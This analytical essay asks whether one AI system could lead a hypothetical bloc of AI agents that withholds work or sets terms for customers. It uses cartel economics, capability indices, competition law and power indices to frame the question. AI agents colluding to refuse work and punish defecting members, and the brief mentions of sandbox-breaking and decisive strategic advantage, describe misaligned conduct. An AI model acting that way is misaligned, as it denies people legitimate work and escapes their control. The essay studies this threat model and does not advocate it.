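# Prospects for one AI system holding a dominant share of capability

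## The question and the background it needs

A cartel is a group of suppliers who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually by selling less to raise prices. Some cartels have one member much larger than the rest. De Beers, a South African company, mined nearly half of the world's rough gem diamonds in 1990 and marketed about 80% of world production, according to *De Beers Consolidated Mines Limited/De Beers Centenary AG*. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 article *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All* describes Saudi Arabia as the biggest and lowest-cost producer in OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and the one with the most idle capacity.

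AI agents might one day form something similar. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal, so it can carry out a task over many steps. A bloc of agents would be a group that acts together towards outsiders, for example by withholding work or setting terms for it. If such a bloc formed, would one AI system be large enough to lead it, as De Beers led the diamond cartel and Saudi Arabia led OPEC? "Large enough" needs a careful definition, but it roughly means the other members could achieve little without the leader and could not replace it.

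A bloc of agents from several AI developers is hypothetical, and evidence about how concentrated AI capability is does not change how likely agents are to want one or be able to form it. The evidence matters even if no bloc forms. If one system did most of the world's AI work, a fault in it or a decision by the company that runs it would affect nearly everyone who relies on AI, and they would have few alternatives. If there were many systems of similar strength, people could switch, but more people would also soon have access to any dangerous ability of the best system.

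### From a training run to running copies

A frontier model, one at or near the best capability anyone has reached, begins as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to improve later ones. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on human judgements of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct result.

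Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that are easy to copy. The developer loads the same weights onto many chips and runs many copies at once, each with its own task and its own record of the conversation so far. One model can therefore answer a student, repair a program and draft a contract at the same time. So "system" here means a trained model together with all its running copies, and its size depends both on how good each copy is and on how many copies the developer can afford to run.

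The second of these depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Because chips differ so much, researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with it, equivalent to about 2 million H100e, or two and a half H100s per chip. Those estimates come from *Leading AI companies*, the research institute Epoch AI's collection of data on the industry. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

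Few organisations can afford to build the most powerful AI systems, which Epoch AI credits to a handful of companies and research laboratories. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

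Developers also differ in whether they publish a model's weights. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or rents, and customers pay to send it work. The developer can change the model, switch it off or refuse a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough chips can download the model, run it and train it further. The release can't be undone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. A capable open-weight model on somebody else's computers would make it harder for a bloc to withhold some kind of work.

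### How researchers measure capability

To measure how far one model leads another, researchers need to score both on the same scale. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems. But within one to three years the best models solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, and researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in the 2026 version described in Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, A can be compared with C through B's results. Google DeepMind, whose own models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers helped write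 the paper. Epoch AI produces the index itself independently.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula gives an expected score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises above that level and zero as it falls below. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values together from benchmark results alone, without using the models' release dates or compute. It publishes a range of uncertainty with each score and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

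The slope strongly affects how much a given rise in the index raises the score. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index takes the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, the same rise takes it only from 39% to 59%. In a headline about a rival "falling far behind" on one benchmark, much of the apparent gap may therefore come from the choice of benchmark.

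In data that Epoch AI published with an explanation of the index, GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 125.7 and solved 1% of a problem set modelled on an American school mathematics contest, while GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, solved 87%. On a much easier set of school word problems, GPT-4 had already scored 92%, so later models had little room to score higher. Epoch AI reported in a later analysis that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after it. At the faster pace, a lead of five points is worth roughly four months.

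Equal differences in ECI score may not be equal differences in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the spacing. The essay also suggests that the apparent speed-up of 2024 may come from how researchers build and choose benchmarks. The point about spacing seems right, so a model at 150 can't be called 20% more capable than one at 125, and nobody can add up ECI scores to work out a system's share of the total. Leads in months are safer to use because they compare the dates at which two models reached the same score, which doesn't require the points to be equally spaced. They still miss whatever the benchmarks leave out.

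METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks, and for most tasks it averages their successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating success to task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

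A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. On tasks it can do, an agent is typically several times faster than a human. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and nearly all involve computers in some technical way. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

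The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. However, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If two models are both above that mark, their horizons are little help in judging which is ahead, or by how much. The ECI is therefore more useful for measuring leads at the very top, despite its faults.

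### Why cartel members defect, and what a large one can do

Suppose ten producers agree to sell a fifth less, and the price rises. Any one of them can earn more by quietly selling its old amount at the new price, since one small producer's extra goods barely lower the price. All ten have this incentive, and if they all act on it, the price falls back to its old level.

Cartel members cooperate mostly because they expect years of high prices, which they could lose if the others notice them cheating and stop cooperating. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on private cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out that this works better with fewer members, because each has a larger share of the joint profits to lose. They found that members of successful cartels put much of their effort into monitoring one another, through regular reports or a joint sales office, and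 preferred this to fighting expensive price wars after someone cheated.

A large cartel member has less reason to cheat than a small one. If it supplies half the market, its extra sales push down the price of everything else it sells, and it may gain from holding the price up even when others do not help. It can do this by cutting its own output to make up for what the others oversell, a role economists call swing producer. Griffin and Neilson (1994) concluded in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards* that Saudi Arabia played this role from 1983 until the summer of 1985, and gave it up when it was earning less than it could have earned with every producer acting for itself. They interpreted its later strategy as punishing other members when their cheating became excessive, which in practice means tolerating a little.

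Punishment costs the punisher money too, so a sensible leader punishes selectively. Bergenstock's *A Cartel's response to cheating* reports that De Beers allegedly flooded the market with low-grade industrial stones when Zaire tried to leave the diamond cartel, yet bought up extra stock when Russia, a far bigger source of gems, leaked stones in the 1990s. A price war over gems would have hurt De Beers itself, so tolerance was probably the cheaper way to keep prices up, though it can look like weakness from outside.

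A cartel's largest member can also weaken it. If that member breaks the agreement, the others may be too small to do anything about it. Sometimes a large producer never fully joins. In 1990 an attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide collapsed within the year after one major producer refused to go along. Levenstein and Suslow found that entry by outsiders and quarrels over terms broke up more cartels than cheating did, and a strong leader does not necessarily prevent entry. High prices attract outsiders, and the longer a cartel lasts, the more time they have to set up. The cases came partly from prosecutors' files and excluded state-run cartels such as OPEC, so the ranking may not hold for all cartels.

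In a bloc of AI agents, the cheat would be a member that accepts work the others have agreed to refuse. The entrant would be a capable model outside the bloc, either from a new developer or with open weights, that serves the customers the bloc turns away.

### Two expectations

Some people expect frontier AI capability to end up with a single project. They think one project's lead will eventually become lasting, most likely because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and the project with the best system will improve fastest. Others expect capability to stay spread across several developers of nearly equal strength, with followers close behind.

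Researchers can already measure some of the differences between the two expectations. If the first is right, the leader's advantage in months should eventually grow, and the same developer should stay in front from one generation of models to the next. If the second is right, the lead should keep changing hands and the followers' lag should stay short. Compute complicates this, since a developer could have the best model without the chips to run most of the world's copies, or the reverse. The truth could also fall between the two expectations, with two or three developers pulling ahead of everyone else but staying level with one another.

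## What counts as one system and as a dominant share

### Which copies to count together

Whether any AI system has a dominant share depends on what counts as one system. In an invented example, the world runs ten million copies of AI models, all from four developers. Developer A, in the United States, has three models: its newest accounts for 30% of the copies, the predecessor for 10%, and a small, cheap model for 15%. Developer B, also American, has one model with 20%. Developer C, in China, has published an open-weight model that a thousand owners run on their own chips, and those copies make up 15%. Developer D, also in China, runs a closed model with the last 10%. The largest share is 30% if each model counts as one system, but 55% if all of a developer's models count as one.

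| Unit | Largest holder | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|
| A single running copy | any of them | 0.00001% |
| One trained model with all its copies | A's newest model | 30% |
| A model family (successive versions of one model) | A's newest model and its predecessor | 40% |
| A developer | A | 55% |
| A country | United States | 75% |

Copies are best counted as one system at the level where they could be made to act together. A government can give orders to all the companies in its territory, so the country matters for export controls. A developer can raise its prices or cut off a customer, whichever of its models the customer uses. But a bloc of AI agents, unlike a bloc of AI companies, would depend on how the models behave. That comes largely from their weights, so the natural member of such a bloc is one trained model with all its copies. This assumes that the copies would act alike,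 which is an open question.

Developer C's open-weight model is the hardest to classify. All thousand owners have the same weights, so a flaw in the weights affects them all, and in that sense the model is one system with 15% of the copies. But nobody can switch off all the copies or give them all new instructions. If the model began refusing some kind of work, any owner with enough skill could try to train the refusal away. When assessing whether work could be withheld, it is therefore more accurate to count a thousand suppliers with 0.015% each.

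Developer A's two models may behave quite differently, but A can move chips from the large one to the small one whenever it likes, so their 30% and 15% shares could change within days. A can also switch off either model. If the two joined a bloc against A's wishes, they would be separate members, but the bloc could lose both at once.

The two counts also differ when a developer replaces a model. When A retires the older model and gives its chips to the new one, a count by trained model loses one member and another grows from 30% to 40%, while a count by developer stays the same. The difference matters because a model that will be retired in six months has few future profits to lose by cheating, unless its successor would keep to the same terms. Counting the two models as one member assumes the successor would do so, so it is safer to count them separately until there is evidence that it would.

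Competition law has a related problem because legally separate companies can act as one. EU law allows for "collective dominance", in which several firms are dominant together. According to Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct*, the European Commission has rarely used the idea, but its 2026 guidelines include a fairly long section on firms that coordinate without any agreement. A footnote there says algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance because they make coordination easier in complex markets.

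### What can be added up

A share also needs a total, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no meaningful total, so a claim that some system has "60% of capability" on the ECI means nothing. If three models scored 150, 145 and 140, the best would have 34% of the sum. But the ECI formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch AI could subtract 135 from every capability and every difficulty without changing any of its predictions. The models would then score 15, 10 and 5, and the best would have 50%.

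Researchers can add up compute across different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Compute is also hard to expand quickly, which makes it a good guide to how much work a developer could take on. But a chip total doesn't show how many of the chips are used to train new models and how many to serve customers. It also doesn't account for efficiency. A developer whose model needs half the computation per task can do twice the work on the same chips.

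Running copies are closer to what people mean by an AI workforce, but they are hard to count because a server can load one set of weights and work on many conversations at once. Counting the tasks in progress at one moment avoids this problem, though it still counts a small model sorting emails the same as a frontier model designing a chip.

Another option is to count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token count measures how much a system is used, not just its capacity. But a long-winded model uses more tokens than a concise one to reach the same answer, and a model that first writes out pages of reasoning uses even more. Developers also split text into tokens differently.

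Unlike the other totals, revenue gives more weight to work that customers value. But if a developer halves its prices and its customers send the same work as before, its revenue share falls even though its models do just as much. Revenue also leaves out free use and the work a developer's models do for the developer itself, including AI research. And when a thousand owners run C's open-weight model on their own chips, C may earn nothing from it. Revenue will therefore tend to understate Chinese developers' share, since many of them publish their weights.

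Other measures, such as the gap in ECI points or the lead in months, describe a leader's advantage but not its share. The lead in months depends on the pace of progress. Five ECI points equal about four months of progress at the recent pace, but would have equaled seven and a half at the pace before April 2024. If progress slowed, a leader's lead in months could grow even if its capability gap did not.

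A system can also be the only one past some threshold, for example the only one able to find and exploit a certain class of software flaw. Its lead then becomes a share, because it has 100% of the work that only it can do. This is the problem of market definition in competition law, where a firm's share depends on which products count as rivals to its own. The leading system might have 20% of the market for routine programming and, for a few months, all of the market for the hardest programming. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any frontier model appear to have a monopoly.

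### Legal thresholds

Competition authorities have had to decide how large a share is cause for concern, and their numbers are a useful starting point. The most common measure of concentration in a whole market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. The HHI is 10,000 when one firm has the entire market and 100 when a hundred firms have equal shares. In the invented market above, it is 1,950 if each trained model is counted separately and 3,750 if each developer's models are counted together.

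In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes this as a tightening of the 2010 guidelines, which used thresholds of 2,500 and 200. The agencies also presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the HHI by more than 100. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* traces the 30% figure to a 1963 Supreme Court case. The second Trump administration kept these guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post.

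These are tests for mergers, and a high HHI doesn't mean that one firm is dominant. Five firms with 20% each give an HHI of 2,000. Four firms with 25% each give 2,500, as does a market where one firm has 40% and four others have 15% each. If the four equal firms formed a bloc, it would have no natural leader, while in the second market the firm with 40% is the obvious candidate. The HHI is useful for tracking concentration over time, but it can't show whether one firm leads.

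The EU guidelines adopted on 3 September 2026 are more helpful here because they deal with the position of a single firm. As Dechert's *'Abuse Of Dominance' Guidelines Adopted* (2026) summarises them, a lasting share of 50% or more is evidence of dominance, barring exceptional circumstances, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. The Commission can still find dominance below 40% if customers depend on the firm or if its competitors have too little capacity. Both exceptions could easily apply to AI, since a company may have built its software around one model, and rivals can't serve a rush of new customers without spare chips.

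### Vetoes and decisive advantages

Game theory offers a more direct and exact test than market share of whether the others could manage without the leader. Let v(S) be the most that a group S of players can earn by working together. A player k is a veto player if v(S) = 0 for every group S that leaves k out.

Muto, Nakayama, Potters and Tijs used this idea in 1988 to define "big boss games", which Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer (2000), in *Cooperative Games Arising From Information Sharing Situations*, restate. Adding a player must never reduce what a group can earn, one player k must have a veto, and every group S that includes k must satisfy

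v(N) − v(S) ≥ Σ [v(N) − v(N without i)]

where N is the group of all players and the sum runs over every player i outside S. In words, losing several small players together costs at least as much as the separate costs of losing each of them. Each small player is fairly easy to do without, and they have some strength only if they stick together.

In one of the paper's examples, a monster is hiding in one of eight rooms, and the boss earns 160 for finding it. Each of three informants knows one digit of the room's three-digit binary number, so each answer halves the number of possible rooms. If the boss can look in three rooms, the expected reward is 60 without help, 120 with one informant, and 160 with two or three.

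A division of the reward is stable if no group could do better by leaving and working on its own. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core. In the core, a single informant can get anything from 0 to 60, and the standard compromise is half the maximum, or 30. With two informants, each can get at most 40, and the compromise is 20 each. With all three, the boss keeps the whole 160, because any one informant could leave without reducing the reward.

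The result changes if the boss can look in only one room. The expected reward is then 20 for the boss alone, 40 with one informant, 80 with two and 160 with three. The boss still has a veto, but each informant now adds 80 to the full group's reward, so this is no longer a big boss game. In one stable division, the boss gets only 20 and the informants share the other 140. To be guaranteed most of the gains, a leader therefore needs both a veto and members who are good substitutes for one another.

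The veto condition, read literally, is too strict for AI because several less capable models can always do something without the leader. A workable version depends on how much the others could still do without the leader and how long they would need to replace it. The replacement could also come from outside the bloc.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. This is different in kind from a high market share. De Beers controlled most of the diamond trade and was nowhere near having such an advantage. A system with a decisive advantage also wouldn't need allies, whereas a player with a veto can stop the others but usually needs them to get anything done. Whether any lead in AI is likely to become a decisive advantage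 depends mostly on what happens once AI does AI research.

### How much power a share gives

A power index is one way to measure the wide range of power between a small share and a veto. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed the best-known one. In this index, committee members join in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member who gives the proposal enough votes to pass is pivotal. A member's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

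Suppose one system runs 40% of the world's copies, four others run 15% each, and withholding work only has an effect if systems running at least 51% of copies take part. If the systems join one at a time, the pivotal system is the one that brings the total to at least 51%. The large system is pivotal if it joins second (raising the total from 15% to 55%), third (from 30% to 70%) or fourth (from 45% to 85%). It isn't pivotal if it joins first, because the total is then only 40%, or last, because the four small systems have already reached 60%. It is therefore pivotal in three of five positions, which gives it 60% of the power even though it runs only 40% of the copies. The small systems have 10% of the power each.

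In a sample of British companies, *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies* (1988) found that voting power was more concentrated than ownership in every case.

But 60% of the power doesn't give the large system a veto, because the four small systems can reach 51 without it. If the requirement rises to 61, they can't, and the large system does have a veto. Its index is still exactly 60%, because it is now pivotal in third, fourth and fifth place. The index therefore doesn't show what the others could do alone.

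It also assumes that every order of joining is equally likely, which is doubtful for AI. A system's power can depend more on what counts as one system than on the shares. If the four small systems were all versions of the same open-weight model and always acted together, they would be one member with 60%, and the large system would have no power.

Two large members weaken each other. Shapley and Shubik noted that when there are two equally big holders, the small ones have more power per share than the big ones, which they thought suggested a highly unstable situation. With two systems at 40% and four at 5%, and 51% needed as before, each large system has 30% of the power and each small one has 10%, twice its share. This would be relevant if two developers pulled ahead of the rest together.

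The choice of index also matters. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of joining and counts the successful combinations that would fail if a given member left. In the 40/15 example it gives the large system about 64%, close to the Shapley-Shubik figure, but the two can differ more in practice. Leech's *Minority Control* applied power indices to 444 large UK companies with no majority owner and found that the Banzhaf index was useful for working out who controlled them, while the Shapley-Shubik index was not. For AI, neither index is precise enough for a difference of a few percentage points to matter.

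### Two test cases

Suppose five systems are equally capable, but one runs 60% of all copies and the others run 10% each. The HHI is 4,000, and the 60% share, if it lasts, is well above the EU's 50% mark. If 51% is needed, the large system has all the power, because it can withhold enough work on its own. The other systems can do all the same tasks, but they lack capacity. They could immediately replace the leader for a few important customers, but they would need more chips to replace it for the whole market. The leader is dominant as long as chips are scarce, but it has no decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals' models are just as good.

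Suppose a system is three months ahead of everyone else but runs only 5% of copies, while five rivals run 19% each. Two rivals have 38% between them and three have 57%, so adding the leader's 5% never tips the total past 51%, and its power by this measure is zero. Its market share is far from dominant, but for any task that only it can do, it has 100% of the market and a veto. The veto lasts about three months, so customers who can wait don't need to accept its terms. But three months is a long time to wait for urgent work, such as repairing a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

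The two cases point in opposite directions, so no single number is enough. A system's lead in months on the ECI is the best guide to whether it can do what others can't. Compute in H100-equivalents is the most practical measure of the quantity of work, because outsiders can estimate chips more easily than they can count copies. But compute shares describe the developers that hold the chips, while the possible members of a bloc are trained models with all their copies. A member is dominant if the others could do little of the bloc's work without it and couldn't replace it in the time customers can wait. A 50% share is a warning sign that a member may be dominant, and in AI a smaller share could be enough if the leader is also several months ahead.

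## How large the leader's advantage is and how long it lasts

### Time at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long. The second-longest lead was that of OpenAI's o1, which lasted just over three months from December 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

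A count of new records overstates how often the lead changes hands, because it includes each time a developer beats its own record. A table that Epoch AI drew from its index on 1 September 2026 has 17 new records after GPT-4's. OpenAI beat its own previous best in eight of them, so the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times.

The lead looks even more lopsided when measured in days. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top model 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google DeepMind 5%. OpenAI had three spells in the lead of about six or seven months each, while Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days. Until mid-2026, one developer mostly stayed in front from one generation to the next, as people who expect a single dominant project would predict. The lead has since changed hands more often. Anthropic took it in June, OpenAI took it back in September, and Anthropic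 regained it in November.

Some of these changes in the lead may not be real, so it's safer to call them ties. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, but the 90% range for each score is at least six points wide. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took the lead in June 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September table, but GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead in the earlier table that Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4.

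### From points to months

A model can hold the top spot for a long time with a tiny margin, so the size of the gap matters too. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, or 15 points a year if measured since April 2024. At those rates, the frontier gains one point every 24 to 26 days. In early September 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 165 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later, at 167. That two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress.

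Converting a lead in points to months gives only a rough estimate of how long it will last, because developers improve in jumps and a rival may have its next model nearly ready when the leader launches. When OpenAI released o1, it was 7.5 points above any other developer's model, or about six months ahead, but Google passed it in three and a half months. GPT-5.5 Pro started 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, equivalent to nearly five months, and Anthropic passed it in 47 days. A lead can also last longer than estimated, as GPT-5's did. Its three-point lead was equivalent to about two and a half months and lasted almost three and a half.

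A more direct measure is how long it took another developer to release a model that scored at least as high. The table shows this for some record-setting models, using the September version of the index throughout.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | First match by another developer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini | 2.8 months |
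| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

Across the 16 records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median wait was 90 days. The wait was longest for o3, largely because xAI was unlucky. Its Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score after only 12 weeks.

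If leads were growing, the waits should be getting longer. The median wait was 78 days for the first eight of these records and 100 days for the last eight. That difference is small for so few cases, the latest wait is one of the shorter ones, and GPT-4's lead is still the outlier.

### The standings in late 2026

In mid-August 2026, before the September releases, the field seemed to have two leaders rather than one. Anthropic scored 162.5 and OpenAI 161.7. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta scored 157.1, 156.2 and 155.2, which put them roughly four and a half to six months behind. Google's score probably understates its capability, since its best-scoring model was a Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

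On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. This put Anthropic about four months ahead. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon between the two releases, but it did not take the record. The trend that Epoch AI fitted before Astra's release predicted about 168 for 9 November, and 174 is at the upper edge of its 90% range. Bogaart and colleagues note that faster progress is one possible explanation, since AI systems now contribute to AI research, but that this is a single data point. GPT-5.5 Pro had also started with a slightly larger margin than Fable 5.2.

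Scores from before and after the autumn of 2026 are hard to compare because Epoch AI changed its statistical method. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but one point is nearly a month of progress. Astra's score went from 167 in September to 169 in November. The new method also gives the odds that one model is better than another, which the old one couldn't. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is small but almost certainly real, since Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable at 99%. They put the chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at 72%.

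Other indexes can disagree, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score on its index that September. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1, which may matter more to a customer than a point or two on a capability index.

Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which rivaled it in some kinds of work, whatever its overall rank. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point advantage over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. The comparison is slightly uneven because OpenAI's model has a score for all 122 tasks and Anthropic's for only 113. The leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blogger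 thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways, and kept using Opus 5.5 for most work.

A leader can also choose to give up some of its lead. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. At the usual pace, models gain a little under two ECI points in six weeks and about three and a half in 90 days. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, it could lose most of a five-point lead.

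### Leads in single fields

An average over dozens of benchmarks could hide a huge lead in one kind of work. The clearest candidate in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People solve essentially all the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at its launch in September, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this came from a custom setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which removes that memory to make comparisons between developers fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the custom setup as inaccessible to rival developers. The surrounding software therefore added 37 percentage points to the same model's score, and comparing the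 99.9% with a rival's standard score would greatly exaggerate the lead.

On ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the same series, a large lead reversed within weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% in November 2025, when OpenAI's latest model was at 17.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, scored 52.9%.

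Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of a few dozen extremely hard mathematics problems, is so close to the maximum that the test can't show whether a later model is far better. OpenAI's launch figures, which the software company Vellum reproduces, are 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and 73.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The ten-point gap between Astra and the Fable models is about four problems. It could be partly luck, or it could reflect a large difference in ability, because the last few problems tend to be the hardest.

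When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (the same model with fewer safeguards), different developers led in different fields. The table uses scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Kind of work | Fable or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
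| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | no score given |

Anthropic's lead in the science test seems to have lasted eight days. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which would put it at about 77%. The robot test has by far the widest gap, but Fable 5.1 had scored only 27.6% ten weeks earlier, so a developer can evidently improve very fast on this test. Fable 5.2 also faces competition from AI systems built specifically to control robots, and it beat most but not all of them.

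Leads in cybersecurity are more worrying because even a short one could do harm. Anthropic's lead in April 2026 lasted a few weeks at most. That month, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave only selected partners access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It appeared to be about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack.

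By September OpenAI's own scores had jumped again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on software flaws, up from 78.5% for a model OpenAI had released less than two months earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. In November Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other evaluations, according to a footnote in the company's announcement cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

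The most useful figure for judging dominance comes from a security firm that Anthropic quoted without naming. The firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it had tested. Anthropic had an interest in publishing the number, and nobody outside can check it. Taken at face value, it means that at least one other model could find each of the remaining bugs. A customer who just wants safer software could therefore do fairly well without Mythos, though one who needs every bug found would badly want it.

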